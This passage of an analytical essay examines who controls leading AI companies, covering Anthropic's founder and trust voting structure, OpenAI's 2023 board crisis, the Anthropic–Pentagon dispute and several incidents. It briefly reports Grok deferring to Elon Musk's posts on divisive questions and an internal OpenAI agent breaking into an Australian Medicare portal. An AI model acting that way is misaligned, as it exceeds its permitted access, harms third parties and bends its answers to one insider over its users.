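The critic Dave Karpf distrusts letting the industry set its own pace. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but notes that Amodei's company is winning the race. A speed limit would suit a leader well. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work without sacrificing commercial advantage. In effect, he is asking for an agreement to provide slack because competition does not leave him enough. That supports rules that bind every company, but gives little reason to hope that a leading one will slow down by itself.

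### What protected managers did

From the mid-1980s, many American states passed business combination laws. These discouraged hostile takeovers by making a buyer without the board's approval wait several years before merging the company with another or selling its assets. Each law covered companies incorporated in the state, wherever their factories were. In *Enjoying the Quiet Life?*, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan (2003) could therefore compare protected and unprotected companies' factories in the same place, where a local boom or slump would have affected both.

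Wages rose in the protected companies, especially for white-collar workers. An earlier paper, *Is There Discretion in Wage Setting?* (1999), put the rise at 1 to 2 percent, or about $500 a year per worker. Protected managers also closed fewer old factories and opened fewer new ones, while productivity and profits fell. Like Hicks's monopolist, these managers seem to have preferred avoiding trouble, including fights with their own staff, to building empires.

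There is reason to be careful with this result. In *Do Takeover Laws Matter?* (2017), Matthew Cain, Stephen McKeon and Steven Solomon studied hostile takeovers from 1965 to 2014 and found that business combination laws had no discernible effect on them. If so, it is less clear why the laws would have made managers feel safer.

In *Does Corporate Governance Matter in Competitive Industries?* (2010), Xavier Giroud and Holger Mueller tested whether the laws' effect depended on competition. After the laws passed, performance dropped and wages and overheads rose in industries with little competition, but there was no significant effect in competitive industries. Protection from investors seems to have given managers slack only when they were also protected from rivals.

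Anthropic's founders will hold a share that carries 50.1 percent of the general vote, so outside investors cannot outvote them there. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must also weigh the interests of the people it affects against those of its shareholders. Its managers will have unusual freedom from investors. But its rivals are a few months behind, and if Giroud and Mueller's result holds for AI, they will limit how managers can use that freedom.

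### Who shared the gains

Banking is a good place to study the effects of protection from competition, because American states long restricted where banks could open branches and whether banks from other states could enter. States began to lift these rules in the 1970s. In *The Division of Spoils*, Sandra Black and Philip Strahan (2001) found that men's wages in banking fell by about 12 percent after deregulation, while women's fell by only about 3 percent. Protected banks had been sharing their extra profits with staff, mostly with men. Women's share of management jobs also rose after deregulation.

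In *Sex Discrimination and Product Market Competition* (1986), Orley Ashenfelter and Timothy Hannan compared individual banks and found that those in more concentrated markets, where a few banks held most of the business, employed relatively fewer women. On its own this is only a correlation, since concentrated markets may differ in other ways. Black and Strahan's study strengthens the evidence because they looked at what changed when the protection ended.

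The economist Gary Becker had predicted something like this in *The Economics of Discrimination* (1957). An employer who refuses to hire able women has higher costs. In a competitive market, unprejudiced rivals can undercut him, but an employer protected from competition can bear those costs indefinitely.

This is the shelter argument applied to a different expense. Human reviewers and an all-male management could both survive in a protected firm because somebody in charge wants them and no rival can punish the firm for the cost. Protection from competition does not favour the good preference over the bad one.

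Later studies also find that some people gain much more than others. *Who Profits from Patents?* (Patrick Kline and colleagues, 2019) compared firms whose patent applications were initially accepted with firms whose applications were initially rejected. Workers received about 30 cents of every extra dollar that a valuable patent (a legal monopoly on an invention) brought in. The gains went mainly to men and to people in the better-paid half of the workforce, while new recruits earned no more than before.

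In *Do Entrenched Managers Pay Their Workers More?* (2009), Henrik Cronqvist and colleagues found that in Sweden, chief executives with more control paid their workers more, particularly those near them in the hierarchy or near headquarters.

### Spending on the public

Higher wages for colleagues hardly serve a public purpose. Corporate social responsibility, which means spending more than the law requires on things like the environment, local communities and working conditions, comes closer to doing so.

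Caroline Flammer found in *Does Product Market Competition Foster Corporate Social Responsibility?* (2015) that manufacturers did more for social responsibility when they faced more foreign competition. If slack paid for this work, tougher competition should have reduced it. She compared manufacturers exposed to more foreign competition by large cuts in American import tariffs between 1992 and 2005 with manufacturers whose tariffs had not fallen in this way. Flammer argues that the exposed companies used social responsibility to stand out from their foreign rivals.

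Ing-Haw Cheng, Harrison Hong and Kelly Shue found evidence that slack matters too, in *Do Managers Do Good with Other People's Money?* (2023). They compared companies where shareholder proposals to tighten control over managers narrowly passed with companies where they narrowly failed. The two groups are probably much alike otherwise, so later differences are likely to come from the vote. Companies' social responsibility ratings grew more slowly where the proposals passed, which suggests that managers did more good with shareholders' money when they had less supervision.

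These two results are compatible. Competition may encourage companies to do good because customers notice it, and slack may allow managers to do good because they enjoy it. But managers who spend slack on good causes also choose the causes. Ronald Masulis and Syed Walid Reza (2015) found in *Agency Problems of Corporate Philanthropy* that company donations followed the chief executive's own charitable preferences, and that some went to charities tied to the executive.

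### From wages to AI oversight

In these studies, protected managers mostly spent slack on what they preferred, which sometimes helped other people. None of the studies measured AI oversight, and most covered established companies, which are very unlike an AI developer whose revenue has grown more than tenfold in a year. They are better evidence of how managers use their freedom than of what AI company managers want.

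Some of those managers may well want oversight. Amodei has written about the danger of losing control of AI, and Anthropic's charter commits it to developing AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. With more slack, the company might spend more on human checks, but a founder who considered them a nuisance would spend it on something else.

Managers' preference for a quiet life could help human reviewers a little, because managers who avoid closing factories may also avoid dismissing reviewers whom an AI system could replace. But the same managers opened fewer new factories, and overseeing a technology that changes every few months takes new teams, new methods and arguments with colleagues who want to release the product. Reviewers whom a manager keeps on to avoid a quarrel may not stop a launch.

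Cronqvist and colleagues' finding suggests that a safety researcher who works near the founders is more likely to share in the company's slack than someone who checks a model's answers for a contractor in another country. A sheltered firm might therefore pay for excellent safety research at headquarters and skimp on routine checks of decisions about customers.

If wages are a third of a company's costs, a 1 to 2 percent raise adds less than 0.7 percent to total costs, far below the 6 percent in the invented example. Managers who allow such a small increase have not shown that they would give up a fifth of their profit for human review.

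Flammer's result offers more hope for oversight that outsiders can see. Amodei describes a similar effect, which he calls the Race to the Top. He says Anthropic asks recruits who joined because of one of its responsible practices to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then take more interest in the practice. Competition for staff and customers can reward visible oversight without any monopoly. Checks that outsiders don't notice still depend on what insiders want, and a founder who pays for them out of slack also decides what the reviewers look for.

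## Who has the final say inside the leading AI companies?

A founder who pays for human oversight can decide what the overseers look for, so it matters how many such founders there are and who could overrule them. At five American companies with leading AI models, a small group of people decides who sits on the board. These companies are Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet (which owns Google) and SpaceX, which absorbed Elon Musk's company xAI in February 2026.

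### Anthropic's seven founders

Anthropic went public in November 2026. Investors bought 1.127 billion Class A shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026), for a total of about $93.5 billion. Each Class A share carries one vote, but together they can never carry more than 49.9 percent of the votes. A single Class F share, which has no claim on the company's profits, carries the other 50.1 percent. Under the terms in Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus for the sale, that share belongs to a company whose only members are the seven co-founders.

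They are Dario Amodei, the chief executive, his sister Daniela Amodei, the president, and Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), any four of the seven can decide how to vote the share. If they cannot reach a majority, the share's votes generally split in the same proportions as the Class A votes.

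The founders also own about 240 million Class A shares each, together roughly a tenth of Anthropic. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that each has pledged to give away 80 percent of their stake, and could give away 98 percent and still have a say over the Class F share. If all seven gave away 98 percent, they would own about 0.2 percent of the company and still cast 50.1 percent of the votes.

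The share disappears once fewer than three founders have remained members for 90 days. With exactly three left, two would form a majority, so two people could one day hold the deciding vote at Anthropic.

### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, uses another special share, Class T, to elect a majority of Anthropic's directors, so the founders' votes do not decide most of the board. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with no financial interest in the company, whose independence should let them weigh the public's interests alongside those of stockholders.

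Four of the five seats are filled. Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, and Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank. Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, joined in June 2026, and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs followed in October. Reporting Stubbs's appointment in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, Kahn (2026) expected the share sale to put increasing pressure on the arrangement. Anthropic lists AI safety first among the trustees' fields of expertise, but none of these four became known for work in it. Mowshowitz thinks the trust still looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety.

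Trustees serve one-year terms, and the trustees themselves elect new ones. Nobody outside the trust gets a vote on them, including Anthropic's customers.

The trust fills four of the board's seven seats, according to Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal report. In early October, a few weeks before the share sale, its choices were the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, the former White House official Chris Liddell and the Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan. The fourth seat was vacant, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* by the blogger loops (2026). Common shareholders had elected the two Amodeis, and preferred shareholders had elected Yasmin Razavi. Since the listing, the founders' Class F share normally decides who fills the other three seats, so the trust and the founders can elect every director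 between them.

The trustees advise the company and choose people who supervise its executives. Anthropic gives them no authority over daily management or strategy, so they do not approve a model's release or decide what Claude may refuse to do.

The trust was designed to be independent of management, but its power to elect most of Anthropic's directors has made it possible for the company's president, Daniela Amodei, to help choose directors. Because a single body elects most of the board, Nasdaq classes Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from the rule that only independent directors may sit on the committee that handles board nominations. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Amodei on that committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*

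### Who can overrule the trustees?

In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), lawyers who worked on the trust described it as a kind of modest experiment. They explained that a supermajority of stockholders would act as a check on the trustees, and that the required majority would grow as the technology became more powerful. Critics took this to mean that the trust might have no real power. According to *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, stockholders could apparently overrule, modify or abolish it, and Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked.

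When loops read Anthropic's charter shortly before the listing, it contained no way for other shareholders to override the trust. Converting the trust's special share into an ordinary one required the trust's consent. He concluded that any mechanism for dismantling the trust must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic has not published.

Mowshowitz, who read the whole prospectus, concludes that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. Employees other than the founders receive Class E shares, which carry votes only on limited matters. The trust is fairly safe from the founders if nearly all employees must agree. But if half are enough, a popular chief executive could probably win the vote, since many employees own Anthropic shares and may agree with his view of the company's future.

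Employees might equally protect the trust by refusing to help founders who wanted to get rid of it. That would be a real check, involving far more people than any other part of the structure. But it would depend on people the company pays, and it would work only while the company needed enough of them for their votes to represent more than management's view.

It is also unclear which decisions the trustees can block. Bilanz says they can block important ones, whereas Popular AI describes their influence as mainly through appointments and advice. Both could be right if the trust can veto a few matters, such as the conversion of its own share. Neither mentions a power to halt a particular model.

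### The other four companies

OpenAI's board also answers to another body, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation. When OpenAI became a public benefit corporation in October 2025, the foundation received only about 26 percent of the stock, slightly less than Microsoft, but kept the right to appoint all of the company's directors and remove them at any time. A committee of the foundation can stop the release of a model it considers unsafe, which is a more direct power than Anthropic's trustees appear to have.

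The foundation has no shareholders, so its directors choose their own successors. Almost all of them also sat on the company's board when the new structure began. If the foundation had overruled the company's board, those directors would have been overruling themselves, which is why Delaware's attorney general required at least two members of the foundation's board to be off the company's board within a year.

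Meta and Alphabet have simpler arrangements. Their founders hold shares with ten votes each, while the shares most investors buy have one vote or none. In 2025 Mark Zuckerberg had about 61 percent of Meta's votes with about 13 percent of its stock. Larry Page and Sergey Brin had just over half of Alphabet's votes with about 6 percent of its stock, although neither has managed the company since 2019. Zuckerberg's percentage of the votes falls a little if Meta sells many new shares, while Anthropic's founders keep exactly 50.1 percent however many shares the company sells.

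Musk had about 79 percent of the votes at SpaceX before it merged with xAI. The merger and SpaceX's stock-market listing in 2026 changed that figure, but Musk kept his majority.

| Company | Who chooses the board | How many people |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The trust's four sitting trustees choose most directors, and the seven founders choose the rest | 11 |
| OpenAI | The directors of the OpenAI Foundation | about 8 |
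| Alphabet | Page and Brin, if they agree | 2 |
| Meta | Zuckerberg | 1 |
| SpaceX | Musk | 1 |

In total, about two dozen people are at the top of the five companies. More of them are at Anthropic and OpenAI than at the other three, but a head count doesn't show whether any one of them could change a decision.

### Votes and power

The Banzhaf power index, which the American lawyer John Banzhaf made known in the 1960s, measures how often a voter can change a result. To find one voter's index, list every combination of the other voters who might vote yes. Then count the combinations in which the proposal fails without this voter and passes with them. With n voters, there are 2 to the power of n − 1 combinations, so

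index = (combinations in which the voter's switch changes the result) / 2^(n−1)

Suppose that, in round numbers, Page has 27 percent of Alphabet's votes, Brin has 25 percent, and everybody else has 48 percent and votes as one bloc. If neither Page nor the bloc votes yes, Brin's 25 percent is too little to pass a proposal. If both do, it passes without him. If only one does, Brin's yes vote passes it, raising the total from 27 to 52 percent with Page or from 48 to 73 percent with the bloc. His vote matters in two of the four cases, so his index is 0.5. The same count gives Page and the bloc 0.5 each, although the bloc has nearly twice as many votes as Brin. In practice the other shareholders rarely vote as one, but if the founders disagreed, outside investors could decide between them.

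At Anthropic, the founders hold all of their 50.1 percent in one share. Suppose three investors hold the remaining 49.9 percent, with 20, 20 and 9.9 percent. Their yes and no votes can combine in eight ways. In all eight, a proposal passes if the founders vote for it and fails if they vote against it, so the founders' index is 8/8, or 1. No investor can change the result, so each has an index of 0. The founders' index would still be 1, and every investor's 0, however the 49.9 percent was divided.

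Anthropic warns buyers in its prospectus that their votes will usually not change the result. Wise (2026) also notes in *Anthropic IPO Live* that nobody will be able to outvote the seven. Zuckerberg and Musk each have an index of 1 at their own companies because nobody can outvote them either.

The founders' index is 1 only while they can agree. If all seven vote yes or no, one side always has a majority. But if one of them left, the other six could split three against three, and the Class A vote would decide. If each of the six is as likely to vote yes as no, they tie in 20 of the 64 possible combinations of votes, so the Class A majority would have an index of 20/64, or about 0.31, the same as each remaining founder. If another founder left, the Class A index would drop back to 0, because five people cannot tie. Ordinary investors therefore gain some power whenever the number of founders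 is even, provided the founders do disagree.

The trust changes the picture because it votes on a different question. Treating each group as a single bloc gives these indices:

| Question | Founders | Trust | Employees | Class A holders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary shareholder proposals | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Electing four of the seven directors | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Electing the other three directors | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
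| Overruling the trust, if that needs both founders and employees | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

The last row follows Mowshowitz's reading and leaves out the unknown majorities. The trust's control of four of the seven board seats matters more than the founders' 50.1 percent for anything the board decides, including whether to replace the chief executive. But the trust could lose that control if the founders and the employees acted together. The Class A holders score 0 in every row, though they could matter if the founders were tied.

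A vacant seat can upset this balance. Under the charter in force in early October, the chief executive broke any tie on the board. Only three of the trust's four directors were in place, so the board had six members and Dario Amodei's side would win any three-to-three vote. Switching his vote would change the result in 20 of the 32 combinations of the other five directors' votes, which gave him an index of about 0.63, compared with 0.25 for each of the others. On a full board of seven, every director has an index of about 0.31. By leaving one seat empty, the trust had doubled the voting power of the executive it was supposed to watch, whether or not it meant to.

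The index has a serious weakness as a guide to real boards because it counts every combination as equally likely. Directors usually agree, and those who disagree with the chief executive may keep quiet or resign. Part-time directors also depend on executives for most of what they know about a model. The index shows who could win a vote, but management has much of the influence over which questions come to a vote.

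### Keeping investors out

The main argument for these structures is that investors may want profits sooner than is good for everybody else. An AI company might need to delay a release for months of testing or keep reviewers who bring in no revenue. If investors could replace the board whenever the share price fell, executives would hesitate to do either. According to The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026), Anthropic is likely to ask investors for patience while it spends billions, so it has an obvious reason to want this protection.

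Founder control also answers Alchian and Kessel's objection that someone could buy a sheltered firm and dismiss its reviewers to collect the extra profit. Someone who bought every Class A share of Anthropic, for more than a trillion dollars, would have 49.9 percent of the votes and could not replace any director. The buyer could not dismiss the reviewers for as long as the founders wanted to keep them.

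Anthropic argues that its founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", KSL reports. They warned about the dangers of AI before it was profitable and have pledged to give away most of their wealth from the company. When trading opened, Dario Amodei said the company had been obsessed with safety from the start, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). If the alternative is a board that answers to investment funds, it's reasonable to prefer people who have at least thought about those dangers.

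Investors do not seem to suffer from such arrangements either. Lichtenberg cites finance professor Jay Ritter's data on technology companies that went public since 1980. Those with more than one class of shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. The gap probably overstates the benefit, because founders of the most promising companies can most easily demand extra votes. Share returns also measure only what investors gained, and a company could earn excellent returns while cutting the checks that protect other people.

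Investors who cannot outvote a company's leaders can still put financial pressure on them. Anthropic may need to sell more shares to meet its spending commitments. If investors dislike a delayed release, they can refuse to buy or offer less, and employees who own stock will see their savings shrink. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, advises investors to test whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target. An executive might give in to this pressure even though nobody could dismiss him for resisting.

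### Keeping everyone else out

The rules that stop investors from removing a careful founder also protect careless founders from removal by anyone. If Anthropic's founders decided in 2030 that human reviewers slowed the company down too much, and the directors agreed, the public could not vote them out, and shareholders who objected could only sell. The trust could elect different directors, but the founders could overrule the trust if they persuaded the employees.

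Anthropic is a public benefit corporation and must weigh the interests of the people it affects, but that duty does not fill this gap. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue directors for neglecting the duty, and in a listed company they need to own at least 2 percent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At the offering price, that is about 24,000 shares. People who lose their jobs because of Claude, or whom Claude harms, cannot bring such a suit. Courts also generally accept a decision if the directors were informed, had no personal stake in it and did not act absurdly.

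The law professor Jesse Fried and his co-author Idan Reiter also criticise these guardians. According to Fortune (2026), only three companies have ever placed guardians of a mission above investors in a for-profit business. One was the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's, whose independent board spent years in conflict with its corporate owner. The second, OpenAI, briefly lost its chief executive in 2023, and Fried argues that its new structure has not solved the underlying problem. The third is Anthropic. Three cases can't establish how often such arrangements fail, especially as they have little in common beyond the guardians. But they show that writing a guardian into a charter does not settle who wins when the guardian and the business disagree, a question Stokel-Walker (2026) also asks in *As Anthropic Goes Public*.

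Legal scholars Fan and Nguyen, who compared the governance of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, want corporate law to require a board-level AI safety committee at AI start-ups. Anthropic already has a similar committee. The trust elected both members, Narasimhan and Liddell, which keeps the committee at some distance from the founders. A legal requirement would make the committee harder to abolish, but its members would still owe their seats to four trustees who were themselves chosen by trustees.

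Insiders may keep control of Anthropic over time. After most of the founders have left and the Class F share no longer exists, ordinary shareholders will be able to elect the directors the trust doesn't choose. But the board will then be split into three groups with staggered three-year terms, so shareholders may have only one such seat to vote on in a typical year. The trust's share doesn't expire, and its trustees will still elect one another. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on.

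## What happened when insiders' decisions were contested?

A company's charter sets out who can remove whom, but it gives little control over people who are willing to leave. OpenAI's directors discovered this in November 2023, when they used their most important power and removed the chief executive.

### Altman's dismissal and return

A nonprofit with six directors controlled OpenAI at the time. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to the company but had no seat on the board. On Friday 17 November four directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and announced that he had been "not consistently candid in his communications with the board". The four were OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and three people from outside the company, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner.

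They told almost nobody in advance. Mira Murati, whom they had picked as interim chief executive, heard the night before. Greg Brockman, who chaired the board, heard only after the decision, and Microsoft got a few minutes' notice. OpenAI's 770 or so employees found out when the public did.

Within five days, Microsoft and OpenAI's employees had reversed the board's decision to fire Sam Altman. The Banzhaf index measures voting power as the share of vote combinations in which a voter can change the result. A motion needed four of six votes, so each director could change the result in 10 of the 32 combinations of the other five directors' votes, an index of about 0.31. Microsoft and the employees each had an index of 0 because they had no votes on the board, so the index doesn't measure the influence they used.

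By Monday Microsoft had offered to hire Altman and Brockman, along with any colleagues who wanted to follow them. More than 700 employees signed a letter threatening to accept the offer unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. Sutskever, who had helped dismiss Altman three days earlier, signed it too. Late on Tuesday the directors agreed to Altman's return under a new board, with D'Angelo the only existing director to keep a seat.

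The directors had a clear legal right to make their decision, but if they had stuck to it, they would have controlled a company with hardly any staff. Microsoft supplied OpenAI's computers and already had rights to its technology. "We are below them, above them, around them," Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told the journalist Kara Swisher.

The law firm WilmerHale, which the new board hired to review Altman's dismissal, concluded that it came from a breakdown of trust, not from worries about the safety of OpenAI's products. It also concluded that the old board had acted within its authority, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. The employees had mixed motives. Many trusted Altman more than directors who would not explain themselves, and many were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. But the same pressure would probably have worked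 just as well against a board that was trying to stop a dangerous model.

The formal power is much the same today. The OpenAI Foundation still controls the board, and the board can dismiss Altman, who rejoined it in March 2024. OpenAI also depends less on Microsoft because it now buys computing power from several other suppliers. But employees would lose far more money if a dismissal frightened investors, who valued the company at $500 billion in October 2025, nearly six times the 2023 figure. Nothing in the charter requires the staff to listen to the board, and a board that wanted to remove Altman now would have to win over a large part of them first.

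### Who instructs Grok?

The trouble at xAI in 2025 concerned who was deciding what its chatbot, Grok, told people. It did not involve directors, because Musk can win any vote at his company.

On 14 May 2025 Grok began telling users of the social network X about an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, including one about a baseball player's salary. The next day xAI said that someone had bypassed its review process and made an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt, the instructions a chatbot receives with each user's message. xAI did not name the person. Musk, who was born in South Africa, had often made similar claims about the country.

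If xAI's account is right, one employee put a political message in front of a very large audience without approval. Users noticed before the company explained. xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts, stop employees from changing them without review, and have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

In July xAI released Grok 4. Within days, users noticed that it sometimes searched X for Musk's posts before giving its view on a divisive question. When the programmer Simon Willison asked it to say in one word whether it supported Israel or Palestine, it looked up what Musk had written. Willison found nothing in the system prompt that told it to do so. xAI said the model had reasoned that it had no opinions of its own, so it tried to match the company's line by looking for what xAI or Musk had said. xAI then added an instruction not to rely on xAI's or Musk's stated beliefs.

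Nobody seems to have decided that Grok should defer to Musk, but its answers would have changed if he had changed his mind, which was true of no other user. He had gained this influence without asking for it. Publishing the prompt, the remedy xAI adopted in May, could not have exposed his influence because the prompt contained no instruction to defer to him. Users noticed it because Grok displayed its searches.

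In both cases the users got what they wanted within days, but they had no way to force the change. If Musk had wanted to keep either behaviour, no director or shareholder could have overruled him.

### Anthropic and the Department of War

xAI was one of four AI companies that won contracts worth up to $200 million each in mid-2025 from the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Anthropic was another. Its contract led to a dispute in which an elected government tried to overrule a firm's insiders.

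Judge Rita Lin set out most of the facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. By January 2026 Anthropic allowed them more than it allowed ordinary customers, including offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. It always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a person deciding. The second prohibition was itself a demand for a human in the loop.

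In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two, and Amodei exchanged emails and draft clauses with an under secretary, Emil Michael, for three months. On 24 February 2026 the secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a risk to the military's supply chain, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Lin observed that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger and the second treated it as essential to national security.

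Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The official letter reached Anthropic on 4 March. That same morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, writing "we are very close here".

#### The department's case

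The department's best argument is that officials accountable to voters should decide how a country fights. Voters choose the president, who appoints the secretary, and Congress and the courts set legal limits on both, but nobody outside Anthropic chose Amodei. Hegseth wrote that the commander-in-chief and the American people should determine the fate of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives".

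One can accept this argument without liking this government. If suppliers may decide which lawful operations their products can support, one with worse judgement than Amodei's could refuse to help defend an ally. No general would want to phone a supplier for permission during a war, but Michael also said that, in a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders had expected the department to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the limits.

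The department also needs new versions of Claude, which Anthropic trains. The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, gave this a lot of weight. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority accepted that Anthropic probably acts with noble intentions but considered its motives irrelevant. The company shapes how each version behaves, and the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber".

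#### Anthropic's case

A product's maker may know its limits better than the buyer does. Amodei told the department that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake might cause. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that legislators had not considered when they wrote existing law, so a rule permitting every lawful use would allow them.

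Anthropic had also been open about its limits. The department had used Claude under those limits, given the company a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and recorded no supply-chain concern before March 2026. Amodei repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. Everyone agreed that the department could switch, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. Anthropic contested the punishment, which went far beyond buying elsewhere.

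There is also a democratic argument for a supplier's refusal. Winning an election does not entitle a government to watch all its voters, and a government that can do so with AI needs the cooperation of far fewer officials. Refusal is a clumsy check on that power.

Both arguments seem strong to me as far as they go, and they conflict less than they first appear to, because the department can insist on its right to choose suppliers while Anthropic insists on its right to decline a sale. The hard question is whether a government may punish a supplier for declining. Congress could also settle the underlying issue by writing the two limits into law or rejecting them, and its decision would bind every supplier, whereas Anthropic's refusal binds only Anthropic.

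#### Two laws, two courts

The department used two different laws to exclude Anthropic, so two courts ruled.

| | Section 3252 | Supply chain security law of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| **Risk the law covers** | An adversary may sabotage or subvert a national security system | Any person may manipulate a product so as to deny its function |
| **Court** | District court in northern California | D.C. Circuit |
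| **Ruling** | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the department, 2 to 1, 25 September 2026 |
| **Effect** | The court set the designation aside | The exclusion remains in force |

Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for criticising it. The department had first argued that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation, but later backed away from this because Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the department has installed it. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust the company.

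The appeals court rejected the free-speech claim. The majority held that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on regulation. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" as covering only deceptive, subversive acts, and warned that any replacement supplier would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same treatment.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, judged that it would probably agree, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The exclusion remains in force for now.

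#### Who prevailed?

The department didn't get Claude on its own terms, and Anthropic lost the department as a customer. But the government didn't treat Anthropic consistently. In April, after Anthropic announced Mythos, senior White House officials held talks with Amodei that he considered productive, and the press reported that the National Security Agency was starting to use the model.

Anthropic could afford to refuse. A contract of up to $200 million over two years averages at most $100 million a year, about 0.2 percent of what the company would earn annually at its second-quarter rate. The wider ban was a much bigger threat. Clearinghouse reports that Anthropic told the appeals court it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. In April, the judges refused to suspend the ban and described the potential harm as a "relatively contained risk of financial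 harm to a single private company".

Of these episodes, this one best supports the shelter argument. A company with money to spare gave some of it up to keep people in charge of decisions to kill, and its competitors did not insist on the same terms. A start-up that depended on military contracts would have found this much harder.

But the limits gave Anthropic less control than either side suggested. They were only clauses in a contract, and Anthropic could not see the department's prompts and had no technical way to enforce them. If officers had used Claude for a prohibited purpose, the company might never have known.

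Outsiders learned much more about this dispute than about the others, because both sides argued in public and the lawsuits put their emails on the record. Even so, the government did not show Anthropic the documents behind its decision until after the company sued. Retired officers, former judges, civil liberties groups, and OpenAI and Google employees writing in a personal capacity filed briefs supporting Anthropic.

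### Eighty-three days

Australia's government could not contest a decision it did not know about. In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent that lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models broke into a portal that publishes statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance. In November, at a senator's request, the government released almost 100 pages of emails and texts about what followed. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) builds a timeline from them.

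| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness | 88 |
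| 19 September | The prime minister's office has heard by about this date | 92 |

The email went to an address where members of the public report security problems, and staff found it about 36 hours later during a daily check. It took nine days to reach the prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator. Australian officials therefore account for some of the 92-day delay, but OpenAI accounts for 83 days of it.

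For 54 of those days, OpenAI may not have known about the breach. Its security team found it while reviewing billions of the agents' runs, and a company with less money might never have looked. OpenAI also reported that it had found no sign that the agent had reached patients' records, and it offered to brief the agency. The four weeks between recording the breach and sending the email are harder to excuse, because a few people at the company knew that its AI had broken into a foreign government's system while that government was unaware of it.

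*Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, told Altman he was disappointed by the late disclosure and described the incident in a speech at the United Nations. *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (Kobie, 2026) also reports his complaint about the months of silence. By the time he complained, OpenAI had already decided whom to tell, when and how. Government staff were worried that the company would announce the breach before they were ready.

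OpenAI's formal safeguards did not help much either, because the foundation's power to halt a model's release has little bearing on an agent the company runs internally. The Australian government set up a taskforce, ordered a rapid review and now has a stronger case for the AI safety law it hopes to introduce in 2027.

### Leaving in protest

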